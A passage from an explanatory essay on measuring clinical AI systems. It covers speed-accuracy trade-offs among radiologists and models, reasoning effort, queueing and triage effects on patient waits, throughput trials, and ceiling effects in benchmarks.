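| Neuroradiologist | 11.0 s | 75.9% | 94.0% |
| Emergency physician | 12.2 s | 44.7% | 97.4% |
| Radiology fellow | 20.0 s | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Neurology fellow B | 21.5 s | 57.1% | 94.4% |
| Radiology resident | 21.6 s | 48.5% | 96.4% |
| Neurology fellow A | 26.6 s | 48.8% | 87.6% |
| AI model | 4.2 s | 87.1% | 98.6% |

The neuroradiologist took half as long as the resident and found far more fractures. The resident was somewhat more reluctant to call a fracture, but this does not explain the gap, since the bell-curve model gives a $d$ of about 2.3 for the neuroradiologist and 1.8 for the resident. Among the six doctors, slower readers tended to have slightly lower sensitivity.

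Nobody should conclude that doctors would find more fractures if they hurried. The neuroradiologist had up to 13 years of experience and the resident was in the second year of training, so they were on different curves. Each of them might still do better with more time, as in this example, where two of the four numbers are invented:

| | 11 seconds | 22 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologist | 76% (measured) | 82% (invented) |
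| Resident | 40% (invented) | 49% (measured) |

The values in both rows rise with time, but the two measured values fall from 76% to 49%. To measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy, researchers have to test the same reader at different speeds.

AI assistance can also change how accurate a reader is in a given amount of time. With the model's help, the resident took 11.3 seconds instead of 21.6 and found 86.5% of the fractures instead of 48.5%. Reading faster would not normally raise sensitivity on its own. Having seen the same scans a month earlier may have helped the resident a little, but the assisted sensitivity was so close to the model's own 87.1% that most of the gain probably came from following the model.

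Lu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison of the doctors with the model. The doctors labelled all 671 cases in a single period, far more than in normal work, which may have lowered their concentration. At the measured speeds, the set would take the neuroradiologist 2 hours and the resident 4 hours. The doctors set their own pace, so the results show each doctor's accuracy at only one speed, under tiring conditions. The model was faster than all six doctors and had higher sensitivity and specificity.

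A similar problem affects larger observational studies. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans for bowel polyps, radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found more polyps. Each 16% of extra reading time was associated with a 1% higher detection rate. The extra time might explain this, but slower radiologists may also differ in training or care, so we can't infer that a fast radiologist who took 16% longer would gain the same 1%.

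Cases also differ, so comparing reports by the same kind of radiologist does not solve the problem. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes on average and control reports took 25.0. Radiologists spend longer on complicated scans and presumably make more mistakes on them, which can hide any harm from rushing. With only 27 CT exams in the comparison, chance could also hide a difference of several minutes.

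### Radiologists who read at double speed

A controlled experiment avoids both problems because the researchers set the reading speed. In a pilot study published in 2015, researchers first measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar complexity in half the time.

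The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. If the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase of 17 percentage points would run from about 3 to 30 points. The study gives decent evidence that doubling the speed causes more major misses, at least on these scans, but it estimates the size of the increase poorly.

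In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin object that studies of this question often include few radiologists and few scans. They accept such small studies as pilots but not as a basis for general claims about radiology. Their objection is fair, and it applies more to the size of the effect than to its direction.

Time pressure may also change the kind of mistakes readers make. In another experiment, 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds, and false positives became less common under pressure. Nearly all the radiologists coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept it up. A reader in a hurry may report fewer doubtful findings, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Researchers should therefore report both measures at each speed, because a fall in overall accuracy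 could come from a different threshold for reporting findings, a less thorough search, or both.

### Reasoning effort and repeated runs

An image classifier usually performs the same computation on every scan of a given size, so its curve of accuracy against time may be a single point unless the developers offer several versions. Many language models can write out intermediate reasoning before answering, and the user can often choose how much. More reasoning takes longer and sometimes improves the answer.

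*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 at a given amount of time on 50 difficult radiology images. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy against cost instead of time for three sizes of GPT-5 on 260 ophthalmology exam questions. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts in a fast mode and a thinking mode, and operators timed them with a stopwatch.

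| | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, radiology images | 25% in 10.5 s | 26% in 65.6 s |
| Grok, eye charts | 64.1% in 8 s | 96.6% in 85 s |
| GPT, eye charts | 97.0% in 70 s | 93.3% in 104 s |
| GPT-5-nano, eye-medicine questions | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5, eye-medicine questions | 95.0% | 96.5% |

Taking more time can raise accuracy a lot, barely change it or even lower it. Grok gained 32 points on the eye charts by taking ten times as long, while GPT-5 took six times as long on the radiology images and gained the equivalent of half a case. Four board-certified radiologists scored 83% on those images. Datta and colleagues found that GPT-5 often failed to see the abnormality, and more reasoning about a misread image may not help. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with such images.

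Results for other tasks are more uniform. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning added six to nine points to the accuracy of three openly available models on a benchmark covering ten fields, including medicine. They also trained one of these models to give the answers it would have reached after reasoning, but without the reasoning step. The trained model typically answered in about 0.1 seconds and scored 79.2%, compared with 79.5% for the original model with reasoning. Training can thus shift a system's whole curve of accuracy against time, much as experience does for a radiologist. Duan and colleagues note that these fast decision models still do worse than reasoning models in medicine.

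One pass over the cases is enough to measure how a model's accuracy changes with the length of its reasoning. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a method that pauses a single run of reasoning after 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), asks for an answer each time, and then lets the run continue to the end. A reader study could do something similar by asking radiologists for a provisional answer after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, although the interruptions might affect how they search.

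*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) estimates a mean of 16.5 seconds per answer when reasoning stops at a fixed limit, compared with 72.6 seconds for complete runs. That is 23% of the full time. Averaging the percentages for each combination of model and test gives a higher figure, 31%, because it gives quick tests as much weight as slow ones.

A system can also use extra computation to run several times and take a vote. If each run is right in 80% of cases and the runs err independently, the majority of three is right in

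$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90% of cases. Real runs of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller. MAI-DxO's parallel panels use extra computation in a similar way.

Parallel runs add much more to the cost than to the wait, so a figure for accuracy at a given time is incomplete without the cost. Steps that each need the previous one's result add to the wait. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that its slowest strategy for questioning patients took 16.5 times as long per turn as a plain model. If the plain model replied in 2 seconds, the waiting in a 20-question consultation would total 40 seconds, compared with 11 minutes for the slowest strategy.

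### Why accuracy divided by time fails

The simplest way to combine the two measures is to divide accuracy by time, which rewards fast guessing. The following table does this for CAMELYON16, using balanced accuracy, and adds somebody who tosses a coin for each slide:

| | Balanced accuracy | Time per slide | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 1 s | 50 |
| Eleven pathologists | 80.7% | 56 s | 1.4 |
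| Pathologist without a limit | 96.3% | 837 s | 0.1 |

The coin wins easily. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but time can shrink towards zero, so the fastest participant nearly always comes first.

Counting only the points above 50% gives a coin flip a score of zero, but accuracy per second is still a poor measure. A radiologist who glimpses a chest X-ray for 0.2 seconds gets about 69% on both sensitivity and specificity. That is 19 points above chance, or about 96 points per second. One who looks for 30 seconds and gets 89% is 39 points above chance, or 1.3 per second. The glimpse would score higher even though it misses almost a third of the sick patients.

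The time spent per additional correct diagnosis is more informative. The pathologist without a time limit spent 28 hours more than the typical member of the panel and found about 15 more slides with cancer, or a little under 2 hours per slide. If 10% of the slides had contained cancer instead of 38%, it would have been about 7 hours. A hospital can compare these numbers with the harm a missed cancer does to patients and with the price of an algorithm, though the confounds in the comparison also affect these numbers.

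### Deadlines and late answers

Another approach is to set one or more time limits, such as one, three and ten minutes per case, and score whatever answer each participant has given by each limit. This suits decisions with a real deadline, such as a diagnosis that a surgeon is waiting for during an operation.

Researchers need to record accuracy and time together for each case. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, show what goes wrong when reporting accuracy and time as separate averages. In their simulated laboratory decisions, a computer takes a safe default action whenever a language model answers too late. An answer is valuable only to the extent that it improves on the default.

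In their worked example, the model's answers improve on the default by 0.2 on average and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying the two suggests a benefit of 0.1 per decision. But a model may reason longest about the cases where its answer matters most. If the punctual answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the real benefit is half of 0.05, or 0.025. When all answers are valid, the overestimate is

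$$\bar{t}\,(1-\bar{t})\,(\bar{v}_{\text{late}} - \bar{v}_{\text{on time}})$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the share of answers that arrive in time and $\bar{v}$ is the average value of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.075.

Barazandeh and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1,200 simulated decisions with a 2.1-second deadline. Late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones. Separate averages suggested the model would do about as well with reasoning as without it, but with reasoning it delivered less than half as much value. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the overestimate but not the ranking.

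Something similar could happen in a hospital, where the default is whatever the doctor would do without the AI system. On easy cases, the system quickly gives the same answer as the doctor, so nothing changes. Its answer might correct the doctor on a hard case, but only if it arrives before the doctor has to act. Readers could not tell from a reported accuracy of 90% and a mean time of one minute whether the useful answers arrived in time.

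### Plotting the frontier

Researchers can avoid choosing a deadline by plotting every participant's accuracy against time. The most important participants are those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other participant is both more accurate and faster. Antaki and colleagues define the frontier this way for configurations, but with cost in place of time.

On the eye charts, the frontier includes Grok's fast mode, which was the quickest, and GPT's fast mode, which was the most accurate. The paper also recommends Grok's thinking mode, but it was slower than GPT's fast mode (85 seconds against 70) and slightly less accurate (96.6% against 97.0%). The 0.4-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, so a frontier should include confidence intervals.

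To compare participants on a diagnostic frontier, researchers can set a common specificity and plot sensitivity against time. Otherwise, a participant could reach the frontier just by calling more cases positive. They should also plot each reader separately. In the skull-fracture study, the AI model would be the only unaided participant on the frontier. If readers with AI assistance were included, the neuroradiologist might join it, with a higher sensitivity than the model's (91.2%) but a lower specificity (95.4%) and a time of 9.8 seconds. Which of them a hospital should prefer would depend on how it weighs missed fractures, false alarms and reading time.

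### A joint rule for capsule endoscopy

*Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail rule for AI systems that help clinicians review video of up to 50,000 frames from a swallowed camera. The system should cut reading time by at least 50% while lesion detection stays non-inferior, with a margin of 5 percentage points. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, that a study will accept as no worse. The more ambitious target is an 85% cut in reading time with no loss of sensitivity or specificity.

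The expert group approved the rule with 95.8% of the vote. It describes its values as benchmarks for research, based on limited evidence, not requirements for using a system in practice. In one study it cites, reading time fell from 47 minutes with conventional reading software to 8 minutes with an AI tool, a cut of 83%, and sensitivity for polyps rose from 81.1% to 87.8%. If a study large enough to test the margin confirmed this result, the 83% cut would meet the minimum but narrowly miss the 85% target.

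Study size matters because the whole confidence interval has to stay above the margin. Suppose clinicians find polyps in 85% of affected patients without AI and 84% with it. With 100 affected patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +9 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the system does not meet the rule because a loss of more than 5 points cannot be ruled out. With 1,000 in each group, the interval runs from about −4.2 to +2.2 points, so the system passes.

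Choosing a margin of 5 points is also a judgement about harm, because it allows up to 50 additional misses among 1,000 people with polyps, which may be too many if the polyps are large. The rule allows no trade-off beyond its limits, so a system that saved 49% of the time and found more polyps would fail, while one that saved 50% and found slightly fewer could pass. The rule also does not limit false alarms, although the same group states separately that they should be no more frequent than with experienced readers.

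Still, the two conditions together are much stricter than either one alone. Any department can halve its reading time by telling clinicians to read faster. The radiologists in the 2015 experiment did this, but their rate of major misses rose by 17 percentage points, so they would not have met both conditions. A trial of an AI system could include a group that reads at the same reduced speed without AI, to show how much of the accuracy at that speed is due to the system.

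## Throughput: how many cases a service completes

Throughput is the number of cases a service completes per unit of time. It depends on how many cases arrive and on the capacity of each step, which is the most cases that step can handle in the same time. No service can complete cases faster for long than its bottleneck, the step with the lowest capacity, can handle them. A faster AI system therefore raises throughput only if the AI step was the bottleneck or if the system takes work away from the step that is.

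### A laboratory with one slow step

Suppose a pathology laboratory has a scanner that handles 48 slides an hour, a model that handles 300 an hour by analysing many in parallel, and a pathologist who signs off 12. As long as there are slides waiting, the laboratory completes 12 an hour. Here is what some changes would do:

| Change | Slides completed per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| The model computes twice as fast | 12 |
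| Sign-off takes 4 minutes instead of 5 | 15 |
| A second pathologist joins | 24 |
| The model's answer is final for half the slides | 24 |
| The model's answer is final for 80% of the slides | 48 |

In the last row, the pathologist could keep up with 60 slides an hour, so the scanner becomes the bottleneck. The last two rows assume that the remaining slides are no harder than average. If the model cleared the easy half and the other half took 7 minutes each, the laboratory would complete 17 slides an hour instead of 24.

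A model's own capacity depends on how many cases it processes at once as well as how long each one takes. A model that takes 10 minutes per slide but processes 50 at once completes 300 slides an hour, the same as a model that processes slides one at a time in 12 seconds each.

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* compares the model's processing time with radiologists' turnaround time. The model took a median of 10.6 seconds per chest X-ray, while radiologists' reports took a median of 3.3 hours, and the paper calls this a more than 1000-fold reduction in turnaround time. But the 3.3 hours include nights and backlog, so most of that time is spent waiting. If a radiologist still has to report every X-ray, patients will wait about as long with the model as without it, and the department will complete the same number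 of X-rays.

### Little's law and the reading queue

Little's law connects throughput with waiting. Over a long period in which a service keeps up with its arrivals,

$$L = \lambda W$$

where $L$ is the average number of cases in the system, $\lambda$ is the number arriving per hour and $W$ is the average time each case spends there, in hours. If 12 slides an hour pass through the laboratory and each spends 5 hours with the pathologist, mostly in a pile on the desk, the pile holds about 60 slides. If each spends 10 seconds in the model, the model is working on 0.03 slides on average. A manager can therefore often find the bottleneck by looking for the pile.

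To predict how long cases wait, one needs a model of the queue. In the simplest one, a single radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the scans arrive at random, and reading times vary a lot around their mean (they follow an exponential distribution). Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, start from this model in their work at the FDA. The mean wait before reading is

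$$W_q = S \times \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}$$

where $S$ is the mean reading time and $\rho$, the load, is the share of time the radiologist is busy. With 5 scans an hour and 10 minutes per scan, the radiologist is busy for 50 minutes of every hour, so the load is 5/6 and the mean wait is 50 minutes.

| Mean reading time | Mean wait, 5 scans an hour | Mean wait, 2 scans an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 11 min | 121 min | 6.4 min |
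| 10 min | 50 min | 5.0 min |
| 9 min | 27 min | 3.9 min |
| 8 min | 16 min | 2.9 min |

In the busy department, cutting the reading time from 10 minutes to 9 shortens the mean wait by 23 minutes. The cut raises the radiologist's spare time from 10 minutes an hour to 15, which leaves more time to catch up after several scans arrive together. In the quiet department, the same cut shortens the wait by about a minute. At 12 minutes per scan, the radiologist in the busy department would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

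Throughput is 5 scans an hour in every row of the middle column because only 5 arrive each hour. Faster reading raises the department's capacity (the one-minute cut raises it from 6 scans an hour to 6.7), but throughput rises only if the hospital sends more patients.

A small saving in clinician time can halve patients' wait, but saving machine time has no comparable effect. If a model takes 1 second instead of 60 to process a scan, the patient may wait just as long, because the scan would probably have to wait for the radiologist anyway.

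The mean wait of 50 minutes at 5 scans an hour depends on the assumptions. If every reading took exactly 10 minutes, the wait would be 25 minutes, because long readings would no longer delay the scans behind them. Real departments also have several radiologists, who may work faster when the list is long. The steep rise in waiting as the load approaches 100% occurs under a much wider range of assumptions.

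### How triage software reorders the queue

Triage software analyses scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads the scans, so the software does not add capacity.

Thompson and colleagues calculated its effect for a single radiologist with a load of 80% and a mean reading time of 10 minutes. In their example, one patient in ten has the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%, so it flags about 20% of the scans. The radiologist interrupts other work to read flagged scans, so these wait only for one another. Their load is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the formula gives a wait of about 2 minutes.

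| | Share of scans | Mean wait without triage | Mean wait with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 40 min | 2 min |
| Not flagged | 80% | 40 min | 50 min |
| All | 100% | 40 min | 40 min |

With the software, patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average, but the 5% it misses wait 10 minutes longer than they would without it.

The mean wait over all patients stays at 40 minutes. When flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read, changing their order does not change how many the radiologist reads, so the average queue length stays the same. By Little's law, the mean wait is therefore also unchanged.

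Changing the order in which scans are read can change the mean wait if reading times differ. Suppose two scans arrive together, one taking 5 minutes to read and the other 20. If the radiologist reads the shorter one first, the patients wait 0 and 5 minutes for their readings to start. If the longer one goes first, they wait 0 and 20 minutes. Thompson and colleagues point out that software could lower the mean wait by putting quick cases first. Software that flags disease may raise it if abnormal scans take longer to read, but reading those scans first can still be the right choice when the flagged patients are in danger.

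The software can do little to shorten waits in a quiet department, because at a load of 30% the mean wait without triage is only 4 minutes. The threshold for flagging cases also matters, since software that flags every case or none does not change their order.

A real list contains more than one urgent disease. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), also at the FDA, simulated a list of brain scans with three. From most to least urgent, these were a blocked large artery, bleeding around the brain, and bleeding under the brain's outer lining. The first and third each had a triage device. Patients with those two conditions waited less, while patients with bleeding around the brain waited considerably longer, even though their condition was more urgent than bleeding under the outer lining, which the software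 put ahead of it. Some of these patients did move up the list because the device for the other kind of bleeding flagged their scans by mistake.

Mastrianni and colleagues also compared a radiologist who stops reading a scan whenever a case is flagged with one who finishes the scan first. In a fairly busy department with one device, interrupting increased the time saved for flagged patients by about 25% and increased the delay for other patients in proportion. They assume, optimistically, that the radiologist can resume the interrupted scan without losing time.

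### Triage in hospitals

Field studies mostly find, as the theory predicts, that triage helps patients who would otherwise have waited a long time. In a study by Kiran Batra and colleagues, described by Medical Xpress (2023), triage software checked CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. For scans that showed a clot, the mean wait fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes while the reading time stayed at about 26 minutes, so practically all of the gain came from reading the scans in a different order. During regular working hours, the wait fell for routine scans but not for those doctors had already marked as urgent, presumably because these were already near the front of the list.

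*Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a similar pattern in a study of brain bleeds. The mean time to report a flagged scan fell from 674 to 70 minutes for outpatients and from 390 to 352 minutes for inpatients, with no significant change for emergency patients. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports a study of 484 emergency patients with more serious lung clots, in which triage did not improve efficiency or outcomes.

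*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested the queueing approach on 11,252 CT scans for lung clots at one hospital. The software saved patients with clots about 22 minutes during working hours and had no clear effect at other times. The queueing model would predict this difference if fewer scans are waiting outside working hours.

These results all concern the patients whom triage is meant to help. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that measured how much longer other patients wait, so the field evidence covers the benefit of triage much better than the delay it causes.

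The largest test so far is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of chest X-rays requested by family doctors at five English hospital trusts. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026). AI software marked up the images every day, and on randomly chosen days it also moved suspicious ones up the reading list. Because the markup was present on all days, the trial tested only the effect of the reordering.

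| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the change in time to the report was statistically significant. Part of that gain may have come from delaying reports for the comparison group. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from both kinds of day probably waited in the same list, and flagged X-rays from one day could be reported before those from another.

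With 558 cancers, the trial was too small to detect a difference of half a day in the time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way. Some patients may therefore have been diagnosed half a day sooner, but that would be a small gain in a six-week wait.

The researchers suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report flagged X-rays immediately and to arrange the next tests. National guidance asks for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 172 of the 13,347 CT scans in the trial took place on the same day as the X-ray.

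An earlier trial, reported in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), changed more of the pathway. Specially trained radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a quick report helps most when the next appointment is available.

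### Clinician time per report

If radiologists are the bottleneck, AI can raise capacity by reducing the time they spend on each scan, but tools that mark abnormalities do not necessarily do this. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Hardner, 2026), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because radiologists must determine which detections are real. For example, if a tool saves 30 seconds of searching per scan and each false mark takes 20 seconds to dismiss, the radiologist saves 10 seconds on a scan with one false mark and loses 10 seconds on a scan with two.

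A trial of 911 patients gives his argument some support. According to Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*, radiologists took 15 seconds longer per chest CT with a nodule-detection tool, which was not a significant difference. They also recommended twice as many follow-up scans, which will take up scanner and radiologist time later. However, readers in LungIMPACT reported quickly dismissing most false positives.

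A much larger study of reporting time, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, compared 19,190 chest CT scans from the year before the hospital introduced a nodule tool with 20,133 from the year after. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* reports that the median time from opening a scan to authorising the report fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes (14.6%). The researchers estimate that this would save the hospital about half a full-time radiologist. That is plausible, since 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans comes to about 1,030 hours a year, but the total depends on the mean saving, which may differ from the median.

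Changes in reporting time varied widely around the average. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a fall of 25% for chest radiologists but only 2.6% for general radiologists, and a rise of 7.1% for scans from the emergency department. The largest fall, 41%, was for scans timed to the heartbeat. Doctors usually order these to look at the heart and aorta, where a lung-nodule tool should help least, so something else may have changed between the two years. A before-and-after study cannot separate such changes from the effect of the tool. The researchers also inferred the times from computer logs, which include interruptions, and they did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

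If the saving is real, it could shorten waits considerably in a busy department. In the example queue with 5 scans an hour, reducing the reading time by 15%, from 10 to 8.5 minutes, would cut the mean wait from 50 to 21 minutes. The hospital could also use the time to do more scans or employ fewer staff. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologist Tae Iwasawa argues for using it to write more detailed reports, which would not increase throughput.

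Langlotz is more optimistic about tools that draft the report. Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, describes a study of 52,230 CT scans at an American health system, where AI drafts in live use raised reporting efficiency by nearly a quarter. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, tells Hardner that its drafting tool saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, and that saving an hour a day could help improve productivity by 25% or more. But saving one hour in nine lets a radiologist read at most 12.5% more cases in the same shift, and a 25% increase would require saving 1.8 hours.

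*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-drafted reports combined with AI triage in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then the same X-rays with AI at least four weeks later. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, so they were checking the drafts. Some of the gain may reflect practice or memory, because everyone worked without AI first.

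The same study reports that mean turnaround time fell by 91%, from 876 to 82 minutes. It measured turnaround from the start of the radiologist's session, not from the X-ray, so the figure does not show how long patients waited. Faster reporting explains only part of the fall. Mean time per report fell by 77%, which would shorten a session of continuous work by the same proportion, so the two sessions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in breaks or other duties. Time per report is therefore the better guide to how drafting tools could affect capacity.

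### Patients per hour in a Bangladeshi eye clinic

The most direct measurement of throughput comes from *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023). The trial tested an autonomous system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, with no clinician reviewing its answer. Researchers randomised 105 clinic days. On control days, every patient saw a specialist, whereas on AI days, eligible patients with a negative AI result could leave without seeing one.

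| | Control days | AI days |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by patients with diabetes | 920 | 1,189 |
| of which without the specialist | 0 | 331 |
| Specialist hours | 819 | 763 |
| Completed diabetes visits per specialist hour | 1.14 | 1.59 |
| Completed visits per specialist hour, all patients | 3.36 | 4.05 |

Throughput per specialist hour rose by 40% for patients with diabetes and by 21% for all patients. Specialists handled 1.12 visits from patients with diabetes per hour worked on both kinds of day, so the entire gain for these patients came from the 331 who did not need the specialist. The specialists kept this pace even though the eligible patients still referred to them had more complicated conditions than those on control days.

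The gain also depended on high demand. Far more people wanted to see a specialist than the clinic could accept, so other patients immediately took the places the AI system freed. In a clinic with fixed appointments, those places would have stayed empty until someone added more slots. The researchers chose a clinic without appointments so that schedulers' guesses would not determine the result.

Higher throughput is useful only if the completed visits are good enough. Compared with human graders, the system had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. At those rates, around 5 of the 331 patients who left without seeing a specialist would have had eye disease that needed a referral. The trial involved three specialists in one health system and a test for a single disease, so the 40% gain is a poor estimate for other clinics. A clinic would gain less if fewer of its patients were eligible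 for the test, or if more of them had the disease and still needed the specialist.

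## When clinicians score close to 100 percent

If an AI system and a group of clinicians both get 98 or 99 cases in 100 right, they seem equally accurate, and attention turns to speed. They may really be equally good, or the test may have a ceiling effect, meaning that it can't show which is better because both scores are close to the maximum.

### Where ceilings come from

Some tests produce scores close to 100% because the task is easy. Liu and colleagues compared FOCUS, their model for slides from brain surgery, with seven other pathology models on tissue from other organs. All eight correctly classified every liver slide in the test as benign or malignant. When the models sorted liver tumours into four grades, their accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 50.4%, about the same as always choosing the most common grade.

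Clinicians can also score close to 100 percent on a hard task if researchers select easy cases, such as large tumours, or score the answers coarsely. In the reader study of FOCUS, senior neuropathologists working without AI correctly identified the primary site on 95.6% of 100 randomly chosen slides but the tumour subtype on only 39.8%, so scoring the primary site alone would have made them appear close to perfect.

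The remaining explanation is that the clinicians have mastered the task. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29. They note that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that the task is solved. Researchers can check for mastery by adding harder cases or scoring the answers more finely, because participants who have mastered the task will still score near the top of the scale.

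Scores can also bunch together far below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and use "saturation" only when the leading models are also near the benchmark's ceiling. The liver-grading results look like stagnation, because every model got about half the slides wrong. Stagnation can be mistaken for saturation under a simple rule, such as the one in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* classifies a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best and the median model is less than 5% of the possible score range. Liver grading would meet this rule, with a gap of just under 4 points.

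### Large and small deposits in CAMELYON16

CAMELYON16, the competition to find breast cancer in lymph nodes, shows how the selection of cases can create a ceiling. The organisers split the slides with cancer by the size of the largest deposit, and compared each group with the same 80 healthy slides. These are the results of the eleven pathologists in the two-hour session:

| Largest deposit | Slides with cancer | Sensitivity | Mean AUC | Range of AUCs |
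|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm or more | 22 | 92.9% | 0.964 | 0.924–1.000 |
| 0.2 to 2 mm | 27 | 38.3% | 0.685 | 0.582–0.808 |
| All | 49 | 62.8% | 0.810 | 0.738–0.884 |

The overall sensitivity of 62.8% is the average for the two groups, weighted by the number of slides in each. If nine in ten of the slides with cancer had contained a large deposit, the same pathologists would have scored about 87%.

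The selection also limits how far an algorithm can outperform the pathologists. On the full set, the best algorithm's AUC was 0.184 higher than the pathologists' average. On the large deposits alone, no algorithm could have led by more than 0.036, because the pathologists averaged 0.964. At least one pathologist had a perfect AUC there, which no algorithm could have beaten. Researchers who tested only those 22 slides might have concluded that pathologists and algorithms were equally good at finding cancer in lymph nodes.

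The full set is also arbitrarily limited, because it excludes slides that contained only isolated tumour cells. The organisers left these out because doctors disagree about whether such cells matter to the patient. Including these slides would probably have lowered everyone's sensitivity.

### No mistakes in 100 cases

Suppose a clinician makes no mistakes in 100 cases. If the clinician's true error rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^{100}$. It falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so a true error rate of up to 3% is still plausible. More generally, after $n$ cases without a mistake,

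$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 cases, the limit is 1%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. Only diseased cases count towards sensitivity, so a clinician who finds all 20 tumours in a set of 100 scans could still be missing up to 14% of tumours in the long run.

FOCUS's results on bladder tissue show how few cases can lie behind a perfect score. All eight models had an AUC of 1.000, so each of them gave every malignant slide a higher score than every benign one. Their specificities still differed:

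| Models | Specificity | Benign slides called malignant |
|---|---|---|
| FOCUS, H-Optimus-0, Phikon-v2 | 1.000 | 0 of 11 |
| H-Optimus-1, GigaPath, Virchow, UNI | 0.909 | 1 of 11 |
| Virchow2 | 0.818 | 2 of 11 |

The count of 11 benign slides in the test set is an inference. All the specificities are multiples of 1/11. The models with one mistake had an accuracy of 99.3%, which implies a test set of about 141 slides, or 30% of the 469 in the whole bladder collection. The collection has 37 benign slides, and 30% of 37 is about 11.

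A model can rank the slides perfectly and still make mistakes because Liu and colleagues fixed each threshold beforehand on other slides. For five of the models, the threshold was slightly too low for one or two benign slides. The 18-point gap between the best and worst specificity therefore comes from two slides, and chance could easily produce it. Virchow2 came last here, but it had the highest accuracy of nine models at telling brain tumours from healthy brain tissue.

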